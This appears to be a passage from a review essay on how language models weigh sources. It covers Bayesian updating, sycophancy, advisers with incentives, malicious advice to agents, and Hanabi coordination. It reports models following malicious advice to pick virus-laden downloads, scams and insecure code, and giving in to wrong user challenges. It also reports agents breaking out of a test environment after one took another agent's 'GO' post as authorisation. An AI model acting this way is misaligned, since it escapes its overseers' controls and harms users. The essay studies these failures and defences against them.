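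Bayes' rule says how large the change should be. Suppose a question has four options, and the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. The log-odds of the suggested answer should then change by

log(3r / (1 − r)).

This is zero for a source that only guesses, with r at 25 per cent, and negative for one that is right less often.

The models didn't follow this rule. Raising the source's stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have raised the log-odds by 5.9, but it raised them by only 1.5 in one model and 0.4 in another. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source's stated accuracy was 25 per cent or zero. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a dog, the log-odds rose by an average of at least 2, enough to take an answer from a probability of 25 per cent to about 71 per cent. When the prompt attributed it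 to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average rise was still about 0.44, enough to take the answer from 25 per cent to 34 per cent.

The models could move away from an answer when told directly that it was wrong, but they failed to work out for themselves that a suggestion from a source that is always wrong counts against the suggested answer. One possible cause is training that rewards agreement. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a tiny artificial model equally for following an informative source and a useless one, it learned to follow both, though this doesn't prove that the same thing happened to the real models.

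These models had only two to four billion parameters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models do follow false claims more often when the source has a higher stated accuracy or seems more credible. Text that looked like the official output of a lookup tool influenced them especially strongly, which is reasonable only as long as nobody can fake such text. Telling a model to ignore a source doesn't always work. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two documents and ignore the less trustworthy one, and none kept it completely out of their summaries.

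### Advice from someone with a commission

A source can be well informed and still have a reason to mislead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a rational listener who takes this into account. The listener assumes that a speaker chooses what to say by softmax choice, with the benefit

U = λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's gain).

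The parameter λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one.

For example, suppose a fund is equally likely to be good or bad. Buying it gains the listener 1 if it is good and loses her 1 if it is bad, and the speaker earns a commission if she buys. He expects her to buy it only if he recommends it. With β = 2, her belief that the fund is good after he recommends it is:

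| Commission | A friend (λ = 0.9) | A near-stranger (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

A small commission hardly affects what she learns from a friend, but it makes the near-stranger's advice almost worthless, because he would recommend the fund whether or not it was good for her. A large enough commission makes even the friend's advice much less useful.

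In the first of three experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots were in a picture. They then saw another player's estimate, either because the player gave it as advice or because they secretly observed it. Both models moved further towards the estimate when they had observed it secretly than when it was given as advice. They also trusted the other player more when they shared a reward with that player than when they competed for it.

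In the second experiment, people recommended financial products, homes and medical treatments. The speakers ranged from strangers to romantic partners, and they stood to earn different amounts from their recommendations. The researchers asked each model how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the payment was and how good the product was likely to be. They then calculated how good a rational listener would expect the product to be, given the model's first two answers. For four leading models of the time, the correlation between the model's rating of the product and the rational listener's was 0.79 to 0.91. Models designed to reason at length did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72.

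The third experiment used transcripts of 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, with the brand names removed, and the correlations fell below 0.2. Adding a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at most. The fit was generally worse for longer transcripts, which suggests that other details distracted the models. Wu and colleagues add that the models may have been responding to signs of competence, which the rational listener in their calculation ignores. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

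*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to language teachers, whose recommendations may reflect both a wish to help and other incentives. It reports that models judge teachers' intentions better when the prompt sets out a formal model of how a teacher chooses what to say. With this prompt, the models' judgments had a correlation with a rational learner's of 0.94 for invented tutors and about 0.3 for real lessons. However, the paper's comparison scores for ten other models match, to three decimal places, those that Wu and colleagues published for a different task. The paper therefore can't count as independent confirmation of Wu and colleagues' results, and its claimed improvement needs a new test.

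### Recognising the better source without using it

A model may be able to tell which source is more reliable and still not use that knowledge. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested these two abilities separately in 13 models. In one test, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it would support. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same.

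If the two sources differ only in their records and one of the two claims must be true, then by Bayes' rule the better source's claim is about seven times as likely to be true as the other. A learner that always picks the more probable claim should therefore change its choice every time.

| Model | Picks out the better record | Change in its choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
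| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

GPT-5.4 made little use of the records of who had been right before, but its choices changed by 70 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or repeated a single one. It therefore largely avoided counting one opinion many times.

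Changing the prompt could change how much weight a model gave to a source's record. With the initial prompt, swapping the records changed 1 per cent of choices for one Qwen model and 5 per cent for another. These figures rose to 26 and 14 per cent when the prompt repeated the relevant facts, which the models already had, and to about 65 per cent for both when it also organised those facts and included a general rule for weighing evidence.

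In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how advice affects the decisions of AI agents. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose among online listings that included a scam, and pick a correct fix for insecure code. Without advice, they succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average. When another model that knew the right answer advised them, good advice raised their success rate to 91 per cent and malicious advice lowered it to about 31 per cent.

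Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.54 for good advice and −0.47 for malicious advice. The models could usually tell that the malicious advice was bad, but they often followed it unless asked to evaluate it first. The study used only 24 different tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

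### Too much trust and too much suspicion

A model can avoid all manipulation by ignoring everyone, but then nobody can correct it. Robinson and colleagues tried two ways of making their agents more careful. One was a warning that advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that prompted the model to rate each piece of advice, updated a measure of trust in the adviser, and compared that measure with the model's estimated ability to do the task alone.

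| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Program | 67% | 74% |

With the program, the agents did about as well as they had with no adviser. The program mostly protected them by ignoring advice, good or bad. Trust starts at 0.5, and good advice with a typical rating of 0.54 raises it only to 0.57. An agent that expects to succeed 70 per cent of the time alone therefore keeps to its own choice. On a task with a single decision, it would change its mind only for advice it rated above about 0.9.

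By these averages, the program works better than unprotected trust only if more than about a third of advisers are malicious. But a virus or a scam may do much more harm than a missed opportunity, which would justify suspicion even if fewer advisers are malicious.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured discernment separately from willingness to give in. They first found questions that each of seven models consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with the model's answer, using the same kinds of pressure in both cases. The user was therefore wrong about the first group of questions and right about the second. If H is the share of cases in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong, its discernment is

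d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that gives in equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0, however stubborn or agreeable it is. One that gives in to 80 per cent of correct challenges and 25 per cent of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.5.

Two GPT-6 models did best, with values between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96 per cent of the time whether the user was right or wrong. When the user named a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven models gave in more readily and four became worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. More forceful wording made little difference.

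The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When the user claimed to be an authority, this reduced the share of wrong challenges that Llama accepted from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also reduced the share of correct ones from 99 to 38 per cent. The next table shows how often Llama would respond correctly, depending on how often its users are right:

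| Share of challenges that are right | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 84% |
| 50% | 51% | 64% |
| 90% | 89% | 43% |

The same instruction therefore helps a lot when users are manipulative but is a serious mistake when they are well informed. A company that reported only how often its model resisted wrong challenges would miss this problem. The instruction also made GPT-6 Luna give in less often to both kinds of user, without making it more discerning.

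Models that give in easily in conversation may still act carefully. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents allowed to change an account only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule. They had evidence they could check, because the system showed whether the customer had passed the identity check. The smallest model broke the rule mostly when customers claimed authority.

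### Partners who share no conventions

Agents that work together can learn from one another's actions and messages. But agents that train together often develop private conventions, which can fail with other partners. In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. Agents trained with one method scored about 24 out of 25 when playing with their training partners. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, and the score fell to about 2.5.

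The following year, Hu and colleagues proposed off-belief learning, which prevents such conventions from forming. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects everyone to play well from then on. It uses what a move reveals under the rules of the game and ignores why the partner chose it.

Suppose a player's card could be a red 1, a red 2, a blue 1 or a blue 2, and only the red 1 is safe to play. Her partner truthfully tells her that it is red. If they share a convention that a hint means "play this card", she knows it is the red 1. But a stranger might use hints to mark cards worth keeping, so the card could be the red 2. An off-belief learner relies only on the hint's literal meaning, so it gives each red card a probability of 1/2 and waits to be told that the card is a 1. It uses two hints instead of one, but it never plays the wrong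 card because it misunderstood a hint.

Agents can recover some of what this approach gives up by learning in levels. Once the first agent has learned to play, a second can interpret past moves as if the first had made them, a third can do the same with the second, and so on. This resembles the rounds of reasoning between teacher and learner, and here too, starting from random moves leads separately trained agents to the same strategy. In Hanabi, first-level agents scored about 21 whether or not they had trained together. Fourth-level agents scored about 24 with their training partners and only slightly less with others.

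Even so, an agent trained with off-belief learning misses anything a stranger tries to convey through the stranger's own conventions. The stranger may also read a meaning into the agent's moves that the agent did not intend.

The opposite approach is to assume that partners are good at cooperating. At AAMAS 2025, a conference on multi-agent systems, Robert Loftin and colleagues presented a study in which a newcomer joins a group of "socially rational" agents and no one knows exactly what anyone else wants. Each member of the group learns to do well for itself, and any two members almost always do at least as well together as they would under some efficient, stable arrangement.

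Loftin and colleagues proved that assuming partners are rational and helpful isn't enough to guarantee cooperation at a first meeting, because a group's success may depend on habits that an outsider has never seen. But a newcomer can learn to cooperate if it first watches members interact with one another, and it may need far fewer examples than it would need to imitate them completely. For instance, it can copy how members begin, see which arrangement its partner is settling into, and then do its own part in that arrangement. A rational partner then has no reason to deviate. The guarantee doesn't apply if the partner is erratic or spiteful.

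### Machines that infer minds

In 2023 Hyowon Gweon, Judith Fan and Been Kim proposed that machines should learn from people as people learn from one another, by considering the values, intentions and beliefs behind what someone says or does. They contrasted this with machines that only predict human behaviour or imitate outward social behaviour such as smiling. They also wanted machines to teach by working out what a person already believes and what would help them learn.

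Current language models meet part of this description. They can usually identify the source with the better record, recognise that a salesperson has a motive, and judge whether advice is harmful. But they use these judgements much less consistently, and often only after a prompt reminds them to. The GPT-6 models came closest to the full description in the studies by Basta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, so not all models share this weakness. There is less evidence that models consider an author's mind when they learn from text in training. Famous names made no difference to what one model came to believe during training.

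These studies also measure only how models respond. A model could give less weight to paid advice because it inferred the speaker's motives, or because it learned a rule of thumb about the word "commission". The sharp drop between short invented stories and real sponsorships is easier to explain if the models in that study relied partly on such rules, because a model that reasoned about the sponsor's motives should have depended less on the wording.
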